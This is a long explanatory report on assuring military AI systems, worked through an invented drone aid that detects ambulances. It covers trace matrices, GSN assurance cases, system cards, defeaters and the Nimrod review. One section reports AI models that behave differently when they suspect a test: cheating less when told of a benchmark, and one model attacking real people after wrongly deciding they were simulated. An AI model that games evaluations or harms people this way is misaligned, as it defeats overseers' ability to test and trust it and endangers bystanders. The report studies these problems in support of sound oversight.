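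Agents produce long records, so many evaluators use a language model to grade the records. Richard and colleagues would use these graders for exploration and to decide what people should examine first, but not for certification. In one study they cite, changing an agent's written reasoning while leaving its actions the same raised the graders' false-positive rates by up to 90 per cent.

Some evidence will be available only after the agent enters service. For the remaining uncertainty, *Tracing AI Assurance from Requirements to Technical Evidence* recommends setting conditions under which the evidence expires and naming someone responsible for it, so that the decision to deploy the agent stays open to review.

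The analysis makes a stronger case for the problem than for the remedies. Richard and colleagues inferred the eight weaknesses from descriptions of agents and test methods, without running any tests, and classified programmes may already deal with some of them. Many of the methods they suggest come from recent preprints, and nobody has validated them for military command. Richard and colleagues also leave human supervision largely unassessed, although the promises about military agents depend heavily on it. A reviewer can use the eight assumptions as a checklist today, but a project that adopts the new methods will also have to show that they work.

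### Models that consider whether they are under test

All of these tests assume that a system behaves the same way in testing as in use. An image detector can behave differently in a test only if the images differ, but a language model can recognise signs of a test and reason about them.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned that several properties that let people oversee these systems are weakening. According to the Chinese news report 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the AISI publication found that in 96 per cent of the runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation.

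The model may consider the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it. Anthropic's own audit comes closer to measuring the effect on the model's behaviour. As cheema explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), investigators examined the model's internal workings, and a second model judged whether awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. The second model found this in 43 per cent of the transcripts, up from 36 per cent for the earlier Opus 5.5. Cheema objects that Anthropic reported almost nothing about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

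Models may behave well only when they think someone is checking, and there is some evidence for this. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small and tentative experiment on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, using a task that tempted the model to cheat. It cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it.

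But the bias can also make models look worse. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), all six models handled warnings and restrictions worse in safety tests than in similar real work. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially. A wrong description had the opposite effect from a correct one. This may also explain peralice's result, since the added line mentioned what the benchmark measured. *Models may behave worse when eval aware* similarly concludes that the effect depends on what the model thinks the environment is for.

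This is a serious problem for behavioural evidence because more tests do not solve it. If a language model completes 2,995 tests without a failure, the formula puts an upper limit on its failure rate in situations that look to the model like those tests. Its failure rate in real use could be different, and evaluators cannot correct for the difference because they do not know its size or direction. They can hardly compare runs in which the model suspected a test with runs in which it did not, because it raises the question in 96 per cent of all runs. The few remaining runs probably differ in other ways as well.

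A model's suspicion that it is being tested also weakens evidence of good behaviour more than evidence of bad behaviour. During an AISI cyber-security test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people unconnected with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. They advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, because a model that wrongly concludes it is in a test can do real damage. Good behaviour by a model that suspected a test is weaker evidence, because the suspicion may have caused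 it.

Evaluators are trying to make tests harder to distinguish from real use. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes a method that removes identifying details from real conversations and has the new model continue them. The method also helps with coverage, since the conversations reflect what people actually ask. OpenAI notes that outside evaluators generally cannot get these private conversations. Independent testers may have to rely on artificial tests, which the model recognises as tests more easily, while the developer, who has an interest in the result, holds the more realistic data.

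The team behind the ambulance aid is in a better position because it owns its images. To test the language model that writes summaries for planners, it could replay marked images from past flights in exactly the format the model receives in service. It could also run the same images with and without a line announcing a test, and treat any difference in the summaries as a finding. Finding no difference would be reassuring, but the model might still have recognised the test in both cases.

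For the most important requirements, the team can choose evidence that remains valid even if the model behaves differently when it detects signs of monitoring. If engineers can prove that the program checking the summaries lets through only the approved sentence forms, the requirement to use only those forms holds in both testing and operation.

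## Recording the links between claims and evidence

By now the ambulance aid's team has test reports, trial results, a proof about the export code and several signed decisions. A reviewer needs to know which requirement each of these supports, and a trace matrix records that. For some requirements, the reviewer also needs an assurance case, which explains why the evidence supports them.

### When a trace matrix is enough

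A trace matrix is a table with requirements down one side and evidence across the top. A mark in a cell is a trace link. The matrix is easy to keep in a spreadsheet, and a simple program can search it for gaps. But a mark doesn't show why the evidence supports the requirement. For example, the aid's matrix might link a test report to the requirement to box protected vehicles, without recording why results from one set of roads should hold on another.

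This doesn't matter when nobody would dispute the step from the evidence to the requirement. If the aid must show a warning above 400 metres, and testers fed in readings of 399, 400 and 401, a reviewer can learn nearly everything from a mark in the matrix. A matrix can also be enough when a standard already specifies what evidence to provide. Developers who follow DO-178C mainly have to show that they met each objective, because regulators already accept that the objectives are together sufficient.

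The team needs an assurance case when a competent reviewer could reasonably ask why the evidence supports the claim. That usually happens when several pieces of evidence have to be combined, or when the result depends on an assumption that could be false. Such cases take a lot of work to write. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) notes that a safety case for an air traffic control system can run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. A sensible compromise is to record every requirement in a matrix and write out the argument only for claims whose support isn't obvious.

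### Goal Structuring Notation

The most common way to draw an assurance case is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which Tim Kelly developed in 1998. Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, describe its six main elements:

- A goal is a claim that the team wants to establish.
- A strategy explains how the team divides a goal into smaller goals.
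- A solution is the evidence for a goal, usually a reference to a document. (The name is confusing, because a solution in GSN doesn't fix anything.)
- Context tells the reader how to interpret a goal or strategy, for example by defining a term.
- An assumption is something the argument relies on without showing it to be true.
- A justification explains why a claim or a strategy is acceptable.

One kind of arrow points from a goal to whatever supports it, and another attaches context, assumptions and justifications. A hollow diamond under a goal means the team hasn't finished supporting it.

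In an example that Yan and colleagues adapt, the top goal is that a control system is acceptably safe to operate. Part of the argument addresses each identified hazard in turn and relies on the assumption that the team has identified all of them. That is a large assumption, but a reviewer can see it and challenge it.

One branch of the aid's case might read as follows. All its details are invented.

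- **Goal 1:** Within its ODD, the aid helps analysts recognise protected vehicles, whatever emblem the vehicles carry.
  - **Context:** The ODD is daylight, one type of camera, a height of 100 to 400 metres, and roads or open country without snow.
  - **Strategy 1:** Argue separately about what the detector boxes and what analysts do with the images.
- **Goal 2:** The detector misses at most 5 per cent of protected vehicles for each emblem and height band.
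  - **Strategy 2:** Argue over each of the six combinations of emblem and height band.
  - **Justification:** In an earlier test, a good overall result hid the detector's failures on the red crescent.
- **Goal 3:** The detector misses at most 5 per cent of vehicles with a red crescent at 100 to 250 metres.
  - **Assumption:** The vehicles in the test resemble those in the region where the drone will fly.
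- **Solution:** Test report TR-31, in which the detector missed 1 of 120 such vehicles.

Strategy 1 also leads to a goal about the analysts, and Strategy 2 leads to five more goals like Goal 3. A matrix would record only the link between Goal 3 and the report. If someone discovers that all the test vehicles came from one army, they can use the assumption to find which part of the argument is now in doubt, even though the count in the report is still correct.

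Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), another notation from the late 1990s, uses three main elements. A claim corresponds to a goal in GSN and evidence to a solution. An argument explains why the evidence or the smaller claims are enough to support the larger claim. The branch above would look similar in CAE, except that an argument would normally stand between the last claim and the test report. That argument might be that the developers had never used these images and that the vehicles appeared in conditions inside the ODD.

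GSN lets a team connect a goal directly to a solution, as the example from Yan and colleagues does at its lowest level. That makes it easy to leave the last step unexplained. Teams can avoid this by adding a justification wherever the connection between a goal and a report isn't obvious. Writing down that explanation probably matters more than the choice of notation.

### What a trace record needs

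A mark in a matrix or a circle in a diagram should lead to a fuller record. The table shows one complete row from the aid's trace records, with each field on its own line. All the entries are invented.

| Field | Entry | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | R-12: within the ODD, the aid shall miss at most 5% of protected vehicles with a red crescent at 100–250 m | Nobody can tell what the test was for |
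| Owner | Capt. A. Reid, requirements lead | Nobody has to act on a failure |
| Assurance level | 3 of 4 on the project's scale: unseen data, checked by a team outside the project | A reviewer can't tell how strong the evidence should be |
| Measure | Share of vehicles without a box; a box counts only if it covers at least half of the vehicle | Two testers could count the same images differently |
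| Threshold | 95% upper bound of 5% or less, so at most 1 miss in 120; fixed on 3 March 2026 | The team could choose the threshold after seeing the result |
| Model version | Detector 4.2, with the fingerprint of its file | The result may belong to another release |
| Data versions | Training set D7, verification set V3 | Nobody can check whether the two sets overlap |
| Test conditions | Daylight, no snow, mission camera, the drone's own computer; 120 different vehicles, one image each | Someone may apply the result at dusk, or mistake frames for vehicles |
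| Result | 1 miss in 120 (0.8%); upper bound 3.9%; pass; report TR-31 | The reader has to trust the word "pass" |
| Known limits | Vehicles from two countries only; nine were dusty | The approver may accept a broader claim than the test supports |
| Date | Tested 14 May 2026, approved 2 June 2026 | Nobody can tell which changes came later |
| Approver | Col. S. Grant, who accepts the remaining misses | The decision has no author |

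The fingerprint is a short code that a program calculates from the model's file, so it changes if anyone changes the file. It guards against missing and shared version identifiers like those in Azarang's example. The recording software should not save a record with an empty version field, because people in a hurry will leave it blank.

Teams are most likely to neglect the known limits field, since they can record a result without filling it in. Here, the approver can see from it that the assumption about the test vehicles is weak for a third country. The next tester can also see an obvious place to start, by photographing more dusty vehicles.

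Records can also link to the levels above the requirement. The credit-approval example in *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* uses a separate identifier for each level, so a program can follow the links without interpreting text. The aid's team could similarly link R-12 to the principle of bias and harm mitigation and to the hazard of a missed ambulance.

### Finding gaps in both directions

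The small matrix below links four of the aid's requirements to four tests. All of them are invented.

| Requirement | T1: images by emblem | T2: altitude warning | T3: export proof | T4: tank models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-12: limit misses on the red crescent | ✓ | | | |
| R-20: warn above 400 m | | ✓ | | |
| R-31: put the warning line on every exported image | | | ✓ | |
| R-34: show a notice at dusk | | | | |

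A program finds requirements without evidence by looking for empty rows, and evidence without a requirement by looking for empty columns. The row for R-34 is empty, so nobody has shown that the dusk notice works. The column for T4, the leftover tank test, is also empty.

The program must take its rows from the approved list of requirements and its columns from the store of test reports. If it takes them from the matrix itself, it will miss any requirement that somebody forgot to enter. It should also report failed and unfinished tests separately, because a planned test and a failed one both fill the row. Neither check can detect a misplaced mark. If someone links R-34 to the altitude test by mistake, its row is no longer empty, but the requirement is still untested.

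### Model, data and system cards

Many organisations document their AI in model cards and system cards instead. Some add data cards, which describe where a dataset came from, how people labelled it and what it lacks. Cards arrange information by subject, not by requirement, so the aid's model card could give its miss rate on red crescents without mentioning R-12. A card doesn't replace a trace record, but the record can cite a section of the card as evidence.

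*Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (Powell and Oswald, 2024) examines how cards could help British security agencies assess AI from outside suppliers. The report, written for the Alan Turing Institute, draws on interviews with 28 people and a workshop with 11 industry representatives. Powell and Oswald found that developers know model cards well and can fill them in easily, but the cards rarely separate claims from evidence. Suppliers tend to use them to promote a product, and one government interviewee complained that people could "just write down an opinion".

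System cards cover the interface and safeguards as well as the models, but many have little structure. Powell and Oswald argue that OpenAI's long card for GPT-4 makes it easy to be convinced by the evidence and hard to notice what is missing. Structured arguments make gaps in the evidence easier to notice, but they take a lot of work and vary so much that buyers struggle to compare two products.

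Powell and Oswald propose a system card with six fixed parts:

| Part | What the supplier and the customer enter |
|---|---|
| Summary | The system's purpose, the people responsible, the suppliers and the main findings |
| Mission and legal compliance | Who will use it, prohibited uses, alternatives without AI and the legal basis |
| Supply chain | Who did each stage of the work, and where the data, hardware, computing power and models came from |
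| Performance and security | Test results for this use, the reasons for choosing those measures, and reports from people who tried to attack the system |
| Ethical considerations | Evidence on fairness, transparency and accountability, empowerment, and privacy |
| Iterative requirements | Staff training, monitoring, and dates for updates and reviews |

Fixed headings make omissions visible. If the supplier of the aid's summary model leaves the origin of its training data blank, the customer will notice. The card must also name who fills it in and who assesses it, and keep the two roles separate.

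The completed card, which Powell and Oswald call the assurance case, is closer to a well-organised file of evidence. The ethics part is the only one where suppliers are told to explain how evidence supports the end goal. A supplier could complete the performance part without saying why the results should hold in the field, so the aid's team would still have to attach its own argument.

It is also unclear how much anyone has used the card. CETaS's *AI Assurance for UK National Security* (2024), a policy brief from the same research centre, recommended trials on specific systems before any wider use. The government's catalogue of assurance techniques includes the framework as The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security*. According to that entry, suppliers may be reluctant to share information, but it lists no agency that has completed a card. A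 supplier should ask its customer which template it wants before spending weeks on this one.

Bailo, a tool from Britain's signals intelligence agency GCHQ, is still active. GCHQ's *What is Bailo?* describes it as a central store for machine learning models that also enforces consistent reviews. Each model has a card, and the model's owner can set a date for checking that the card is still accurate. According to GCHQ's *Model Card Lifecycle Review*, the owner also does the check. Having the owner do this is a reasonable way to catch outdated entries, but it protects less against an owner who is too optimistic about the model.

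### Evidence the reviewer cannot see

Some evidence about a military system is classified, and some belongs to suppliers who won't publish it. The team can still link to this evidence by listing in the open record a neutral reference number, the requirement, the version tested, the date, who holds the document, who has read it and what they concluded. The number should be neutral because even a document's title can reveal sensitive details, such as where a drone flew. The record can also include a cryptographic hash of the document, which lets a cleared reader confirm later that nobody has altered it.

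If the 120 vehicles in TR-31 came from images of a secret operation, the open record could include the fact that the detector missed one, but not the drone's location. A reviewer without clearance could check the arithmetic, but not the assumption that these vehicles resemble those in the region of use, because that requires knowing the location. The reviewer also couldn't look for wrong labels or ask for the results by terrain, and would have to rely on the judgement of whoever read the full report for all of these checks.

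The team can reduce this loss by asking a cleared person outside the project to answer set questions in an open statement. The questions might be how many places the images came from, whether any of the same vehicles appeared in the training data, and whether the vehicles look like those in the region of use. The team should also record that the reviewer hasn't seen the evidence. Otherwise the approver may think two people checked the report when only one did.

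Powell and Oswald rely mainly on contracts to handle suppliers' secrets. A contract can let an independent auditor inspect the supplier's material in escrow, where a trusted third party holds it. The customer learns what the auditor found, but may be unable to run a new test when another question comes up. A vetted employee of the supplier can discuss sensitive details with the customer, but is not independent of the supplier.

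A third option is a warranty, such as a promise that the supplier obtained its data lawfully. If the promise turns out to be false, the customer has a legal claim, but until then the customer knows no more about the data than before. Powell and Oswald doubt that such incomplete knowledge is always enough for national security. If the supplier won't cooperate at all, the customer has to fill in what it can and decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

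A simpler problem is that local copies of records held in another system stop matching the originals over time. GCHQ's *Creating a mirrored model* explains how Bailo can keep a read-only copy of a model's record from another system. Local users can add notes but can't change the core entries. The copy updates only when someone exports the original again, so a reader should check the date of the last export before relying on it.

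### Cases that software can search

Most tools for assurance cases focus on drawing the diagram, which makes the contents hard for other programs to use. *OntoGSN* (Momcilovic, Gallina and colleagues, 2025) translates the GSN standard into an ontology, a formal vocabulary that software can reason with. Its sentence-by-sentence translation produced 468 assertions, which mostly define the elements and how they may connect, and 58 rules. Under one rule, if an assumption is invalid, so is any element that depends on it. If the aid's team marked the assumption about the test vehicles as invalid, the software would also mark Goal 3 as invalid, but marking the assumption as valid would not automatically make the goal valid.

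Momcilovic and colleagues wrote 15 questions that engineers, subject experts and auditors might ask, and turned them into database queries. One query finds the lowest-level goals that have no solution. Others find solutions that point to no document, and solutions more than 180 days old. None of the 15 checks for evidence that supports no goal, but users can add their own queries.

Momcilovic and colleagues tested OntoGSN by running automated checks for contradictions in its vocabulary and confirming that the vocabulary could express their questions. They say that OntoGSN doesn't check whether the statements in a case are valid. So if the team attached the altitude report to Goal 3, the query would find a goal with evidence and report no problem.

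Other software proposes links that people never recorded, by comparing the wording of documents. *TraceLLM (2026)* tests how well language models do this when given different instructions. *ReqToCode (2026)* cites a system by Niu and colleagues that reached 98.87 per cent accuracy when checking links between automotive requirements. At that rate, about 11 links in 1,000 would be wrong. *ReqToCode* also objects that all such methods work after the fact. An engineer who has just run a test knows which requirement it was for, and can record the link in a few seconds.

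### Automated drafting and review

Researchers are also trying to automate the writing of whole cases. *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation (2026)* does this for the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Language models seem to be better at listing the elements of a case than at connecting them. Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026), in *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, compared cases written by OpenAI's GPT-4o with human cases for the same systems. They could pair 75 to 99 per cent of the human elements with elements in the drafts. The links matched much less well, scoring 0.18 on one set of cases and 0.50 on another, where 1 is a perfect match. The figures for elements also overstate the match, because the paired texts were often not very similar.

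Yu and colleagues tested four language models as reviewers of assurance cases. They gave each model the text of four human-written cases, with three styles of instruction and four criteria from the GSN standard. The criteria ranged from whether the links were clear to whether the argument was convincing. Five runs of each combination produced 960 reviews. One human assessor graded every review for how informative, coherent and useful it was, from 1 (best) to 5.

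DeepSeek-R1 with step-by-step instructions and a worked example had the best average, 1.95, where lower is better. GPT-4o with neither averaged 3.59. In the case for a pump that delivers pain relief, DeepSeek-R1 correctly reported that the claim "Overinfusion is mitigated" had no support. Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that two goals in that case lacked evidence when only one did, because both had the same label. In 9 of 12 comparisons, the models' grades for the quality of the cases agreed less often than chance would predict.

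This experiment tested how well models review a written case, and it couldn't show whether the case's claims were true. Yu and colleagues had no agreed set of correct reviews for comparison. They also didn't have the documents that the cases cited, so the models sometimes treated valid references as faults. All four models came out between May 2024 and May 2025, and current ones are probably better reviewers. But if a case says "the detector missed 1 of 120 vehicles", even an excellent model would need the images and the test records to check whether the labels were right.

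Ikhwantri and Marijan instead treated each case as a network of elements and links. They trained software to judge whether two elements should be connected, and measured how often it ranked a real link above a false one. Guessing would score 0.5. On human-written cases, the best program scored 0.86 after training on other human-written cases, but only 0.67 after training on machine-written ones. A tool like this could point out a link that the aid's team may have forgotten.

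They also trained software to tell human cases from machine-written ones. The best programs classified 70 of the 72 test cases correctly, or about 97 per cent. But 61 of the 72 were machine-written, so a program that always answered "machine" would have scored 85 per cent. The software may also partly have learned to recognise a format, because 39 of the 46 human cases in the full collection were about drones and used a format that none of the machine-written cases used. Ikhwantri and Marijan warn that neither task shows whether an argument is sound. A reviewer who knows that a machine drafted a case could check it more carefully, but humans can also write bad cases.

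Yan and colleagues' method comes closer to testing whether claims are true. Engineers write a requirement in a restricted form of English, and software turns it into a precise statement. Other programs then try to prove that the statement holds for a model of the robot's software, and the result goes into the assurance case as evidence. Yan and colleagues applied the method to four systems, including a robot that removes screws and a safety monitor for an underwater vehicle.

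A proof of this kind covers the model of the software, so somebody still has to show that the real robot behaves like the model. The proof also needs a requirement that engineers can state precisely. The aid's team could use the method for the altitude warning and perhaps for the export code, but not for the detector.

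## Judging whether the evidence supports the claims

Software can find a claim that has no evidence, but a person still has to decide whether the evidence supports the claim. This reviewer advises the officer who accepts the risk. It makes sense to begin with the argument, because a gap there can make even excellent test results irrelevant. The reviewer can work in this order:

1. Check that the smaller claims together imply the larger one.
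2. Check that each result concerns the version and conditions in which people will use the system.
3. Check that somebody has looked for reasons to doubt the case and has answered the ones they found.
4. Check that the people who did the checking were independent enough for the risk.

### A flawed branch

The ambulance aid's trace matrix had no test for the notice that tells analysts to search an image without the aid's help. Suppose the team has since run two tests and added the following branch to its assurance case. All the details in the branch are invented.

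- **Claim A:** When an image comes from outside the ODD, the analyst searches it without relying on the aid.
- **Claim B:** The aid shows the notice on at least 95 per cent of images from outside the ODD.
  - **Evidence:** Report TR-52, in which the notice appeared on 392 of 400 images taken at dusk.
- **Claim C:** Analysts who see the notice search the whole image.
  - **Evidence:** Report TR-53, in which 12 analysts searched the whole of all 60 images that carried the notice.
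- **Check:** The developers' quality team read both reports and approved the branch.

A program that looks for gaps would find none here, since both of the lower claims have evidence and both results are good.

### Do the smaller claims imply the larger one?

One way to check is to assume that the smaller claims are true and try to describe a situation in which the larger one is false. Suppose the notice appears on every image taken at dusk or from too high up, but never on images of snow, which make up 4 per cent of the images from outside the ODD. The notice would then appear on 96 per cent of the images from outside the ODD, so Claim B would be true. But if the army sent the drone to a snowbound region, its analysts would get no warning, and Claim A would be false there.

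The team can fix this by making a separate claim for each limit of the ODD, which will show that it has tested only one of them. It also has to put a rate in Claim A, because Claim A as written covers every image, while Claim B lets the aid omit the notice on one image in 20.

### Do the results concern the system in use?

TR-52 describes a test of detector 4.1, but the drone will carry detector 4.2. The team has to repeat the test because the notice appears when the detector's confidence scores look unusual, and retraining changes those scores. A result from an older version can sometimes still be used. If a clock and an altimeter triggered the notice instead, retraining the detector would not affect it, and the team could keep the result after confirming that nobody had changed the code for the notice.

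The test conditions also weaken the evidence. The 400 images came from only eight flights, so they provide much less evidence than 400 independent tests would. In the trial behind TR-53, each analyst examined five images with no time limit, and every image carried the notice. At work, the same analysts see hundreds of images in a shift, and very few carry the notice. The trial is therefore good evidence that analysts understand the notice, but it provides little evidence that they would act on it late in a shift.

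### Has anyone looked for defeaters?

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence, or the reasoning that connects them. "AI is unpredictable" is too vague to count because nobody could investigate it. The file for this branch listed no defeaters, so the reviewer asked a drone crew and two engineers to spend an afternoon looking for some. They found three (also invented for this example).

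| Defeater | What it attacks | What the team found | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street lights make dusk images bright enough to suppress the notice | Claim B | No notice on 31 of 50 images of lit towns | Confirmed |
| The testers counted notices that vanished too quickly to read | The result in TR-52 | In the recordings, every notice stayed on screen until the next image | Answered |
| The notice also appears on many good daylight images, so analysts learn to ignore it | The step from TR-53 to Claim C | Nobody has measured how often this happens | Open |

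An empty list of defeaters usually means that nobody searched, so a reviewer should ask who looked, for how long and what they tried. An answer to a defeater also needs its own evidence, with a trace link. If the team had replied that street lights were "unlikely to matter", the reviewer should have left that defeater open.

Some doubts will remain when the time comes to decide. The approving officer may accept them, but should see them in a list first.

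### Was the checker independent enough?

The quality team works for the developers, and its manager is also responsible for delivering the aid on time. This arrangement is I1 on Srivastava's scale, a separate team under the same management. That level might be enough for a spelling checker, but not for a hazard that assessors rated severe before controls.

An outside firm would not automatically be better, because a firm that read only the two reports would have seen the same good results as the quality team. The reviewer should find out whether the checkers chose which records to open, saw the images as well as the summary, and could have stopped the release.

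In this example, the reviewer should report that the evidence does not support Claim A. Claim B is probably false for lit towns at dusk, and nobody knows whether it is true for snow. The officer could still permit a narrower use, such as daylight missions that stay in snow-free country and end an hour before sunset, because analysts on those missions would seldom need the notice.

The team could also redesign the notice so that a clock and the altimeter trigger it. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) favour this kind of solution, in which simpler conventional parts guard a learned component so that less depends on trusting it. The new notice would be much easier to check, but it would still need another way to recognise snow.

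### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer commissioned by the government to investigate, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

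The cause was a leak of fuel onto hot pipes. In a later speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that the fire broke out in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The purpose of a safety case is to identify such places before a fire starts. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes the review's findings that this safety case "missed the key dangers" and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool".

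Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified. An argument that an aircraft is safe because its hazards are under control cannot succeed when most of them are open or unclassified. QinetiQ supported the work without having read BAE Systems' reports, so its independence added nothing. Both failures stemmed from a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, which made the safety case seem like a formality.

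The ambulance aid's team could easily make the same assumption after a year of exercises without a reported miss. The assumption would be even weaker for the aid, because an analyst who overlooks an ambulance doesn't know there is anything to report.

Haddon-Cave wanted to reform safety cases, not abolish them. His review proposed renaming them "risk cases", and Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* lists the review's six principles: they should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite. According to a December 2009 statement by Haddon-Cave (2009, *Nimrod Review*), the Ministry of Defence accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases and an independent authority for military airworthiness.

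### Leveson's criticism

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016) and related papers that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Even a careful engineer whose job is to argue that a system is safe will collect reasons to think so. Leveson would have the engineer look for ways the system could cause harm instead.

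The bias may also spread to the person who reads the case. Summarising this part of Leveson's argument on a safety engineers' mailing list, in the thread *NYTimes* (2014), Andrew Rae wrote that regulators may adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence, when they ought to act as adversaries. In the ambulance example, a reviewer who starts by asking "How could an analyst get no warning?" is more likely to think of snow than one who reads "392 of 400" under the heading "The aid shows the notice" and starts by checking the arithmetic.

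Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist, replied in the same thread by pointing to American civil aviation, where the regulator authorises certain engineers, many of them employed by the manufacturers, to approve designs on its behalf. He asked why these engineers don't suffer from confirmation bias "in spades" if it is such a big problem. Another message from the list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, reports that safety case assessors approach their task the same way as assessors in civil aviation, with no sign of systematic bias.

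These replies come from experienced people, but assessors who share a bias would struggle to see it in each other. The 737 MAX crashes came a few years later, after Boeing's assumption about how pilots would respond had passed aviation's approval process. The crashes weaken Ladkin's evidence that civil aviation is free of the problem, but support his broader point by suggesting that people who expect a product to pass can overlook its dangers under any system of approval.

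*Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research indicating that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case without confirmation bias. If so, a reviewer should assume some bias is present and ask what the team did to counteract it.

### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby designed the method in *Assurance 2.0* (2020) partly to answer this criticism. It keeps the usual structure of claims, arguments and evidence but requires the team to actively search for defeaters and record them. This gives somebody on the project the job of proving the main case wrong. The team can state a counterclaim, such as "The aid shows no notice in lit towns", and build a countercase, which is a structured argument for the counterclaim with its own evidence.

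The method also makes the step between claims explicit. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes its "side claims", which supply the extra justification or assumptions an argument needs. In the flawed branch, the team would have had to write a side claim such as "Images taken at dusk represent all images from outside the ODD", which few engineers would accept once they saw it written down.

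Bloomfield and Rushby argue that no single measurement can express confidence in an assurance case. They want reviewers to consider how well the evidence and argument support the claim, which doubts people raised, how they resolved them, and which remain. Teams can also attach probabilities to claims, but only after judging that the argument is valid and its premises are sound.

Probabilities like these are easy to misread because they depend on how finely the argument is divided. Suppose a reviewer is 95 per cent sure of each of ten claims, all of which must be true for the main claim to hold. If the doubts are independent, the reviewer can be 60 per cent sure of the main claim. If a more careful team divides the same argument into 20 claims and the reviewer again feels 95 per cent sure of each, the figure falls to 36 per cent, although the aid hasn't changed and the argument has become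 easier to check. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) reports that Bloomfield and Rushby themselves say the absolute values for higher-level claims have little significance and are useful only for comparisons.

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway had earlier examined other methods of this kind in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They knew of little evidence that any of the methods would give trustworthy results in practice. The methods' inventors usually offered one example in which the answer looked plausible, and Graydon and Holloway found cases in which the answers were implausible. Bloomfield and Rushby have not shown that their own method escapes this criticism, but they reasonably expect it to, because it applies probabilities only to arguments that have already passed a logical check and because its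 calculations are cautious.

Assurance 2.0 answers Leveson well in principle, but the people who search for defeaters often want the project to succeed. A team can fill a register with weak doubts and answer them all, which would look more thorough than an empty list. Someone outside the team should therefore contribute some of the defeaters, and the reviewer should check whether any defeater ever changed the design.

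### Do assurance cases make systems safer?

Nobody has good evidence on whether safety cases are valuable. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the evidence for the method's value poor, even though all three work at the University of York, where much of it originated. They found little serious research into whether engineers could improve safety more by spending the money and effort on something else.

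The main review they discuss, by Rinehart and colleagues in 2017, identified seven claims made by supporters of assurance cases. For example, supporters believe that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods, organise information better, and make it clearer who is responsible for what. But the review relied on published literature and interviews. Engineers who have spent a year writing a safety case may sincerely believe it helped, without knowing what they would have found with a year of extra testing.

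A proper comparison would be very expensive. Researchers would need two teams to build the same system, one with an assurance case and one without, and would then have to wait for accidents that might take decades to happen. Companies also keep most of their cases private. Habli and colleagues therefore propose first working out how a safety case is supposed to improve safety, and then observing whether that happens on real projects. They also want researchers to test rival explanations, including some unfavourable to safety cases.

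One possible explanation is that writing the argument by hand makes engineers understand their system better. If most of the benefit comes from that understanding, a team that has a language model draft its case would lose most of it.

Habli and colleagues reject some of the criticisms as based on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only write safety cases at the end of development, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists other published criticisms, including a lack of guidance on how to build a good argument and a dependence on regulatory culture. Culture seems particularly important for defence, because a team has little reason to write an honest case if the approving officer never rejects anything.

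For now, an approver should be almost no more confident in the ambulance aid just because it has an assurance case. The tests cited in the case may add a good deal of confidence, as may the record of a reviewer who tried to find fault with those tests.

### A right conclusion with inadequate evidence

In 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, several times agreed with Anthropic's conclusions about Anthropic's own models but criticised its arguments for those conclusions. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concluded that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The report's argument has eight main claims and many subclaims, much like an assurance case. Anthropic claims, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment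 is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent some kinds of catastrophic harm.

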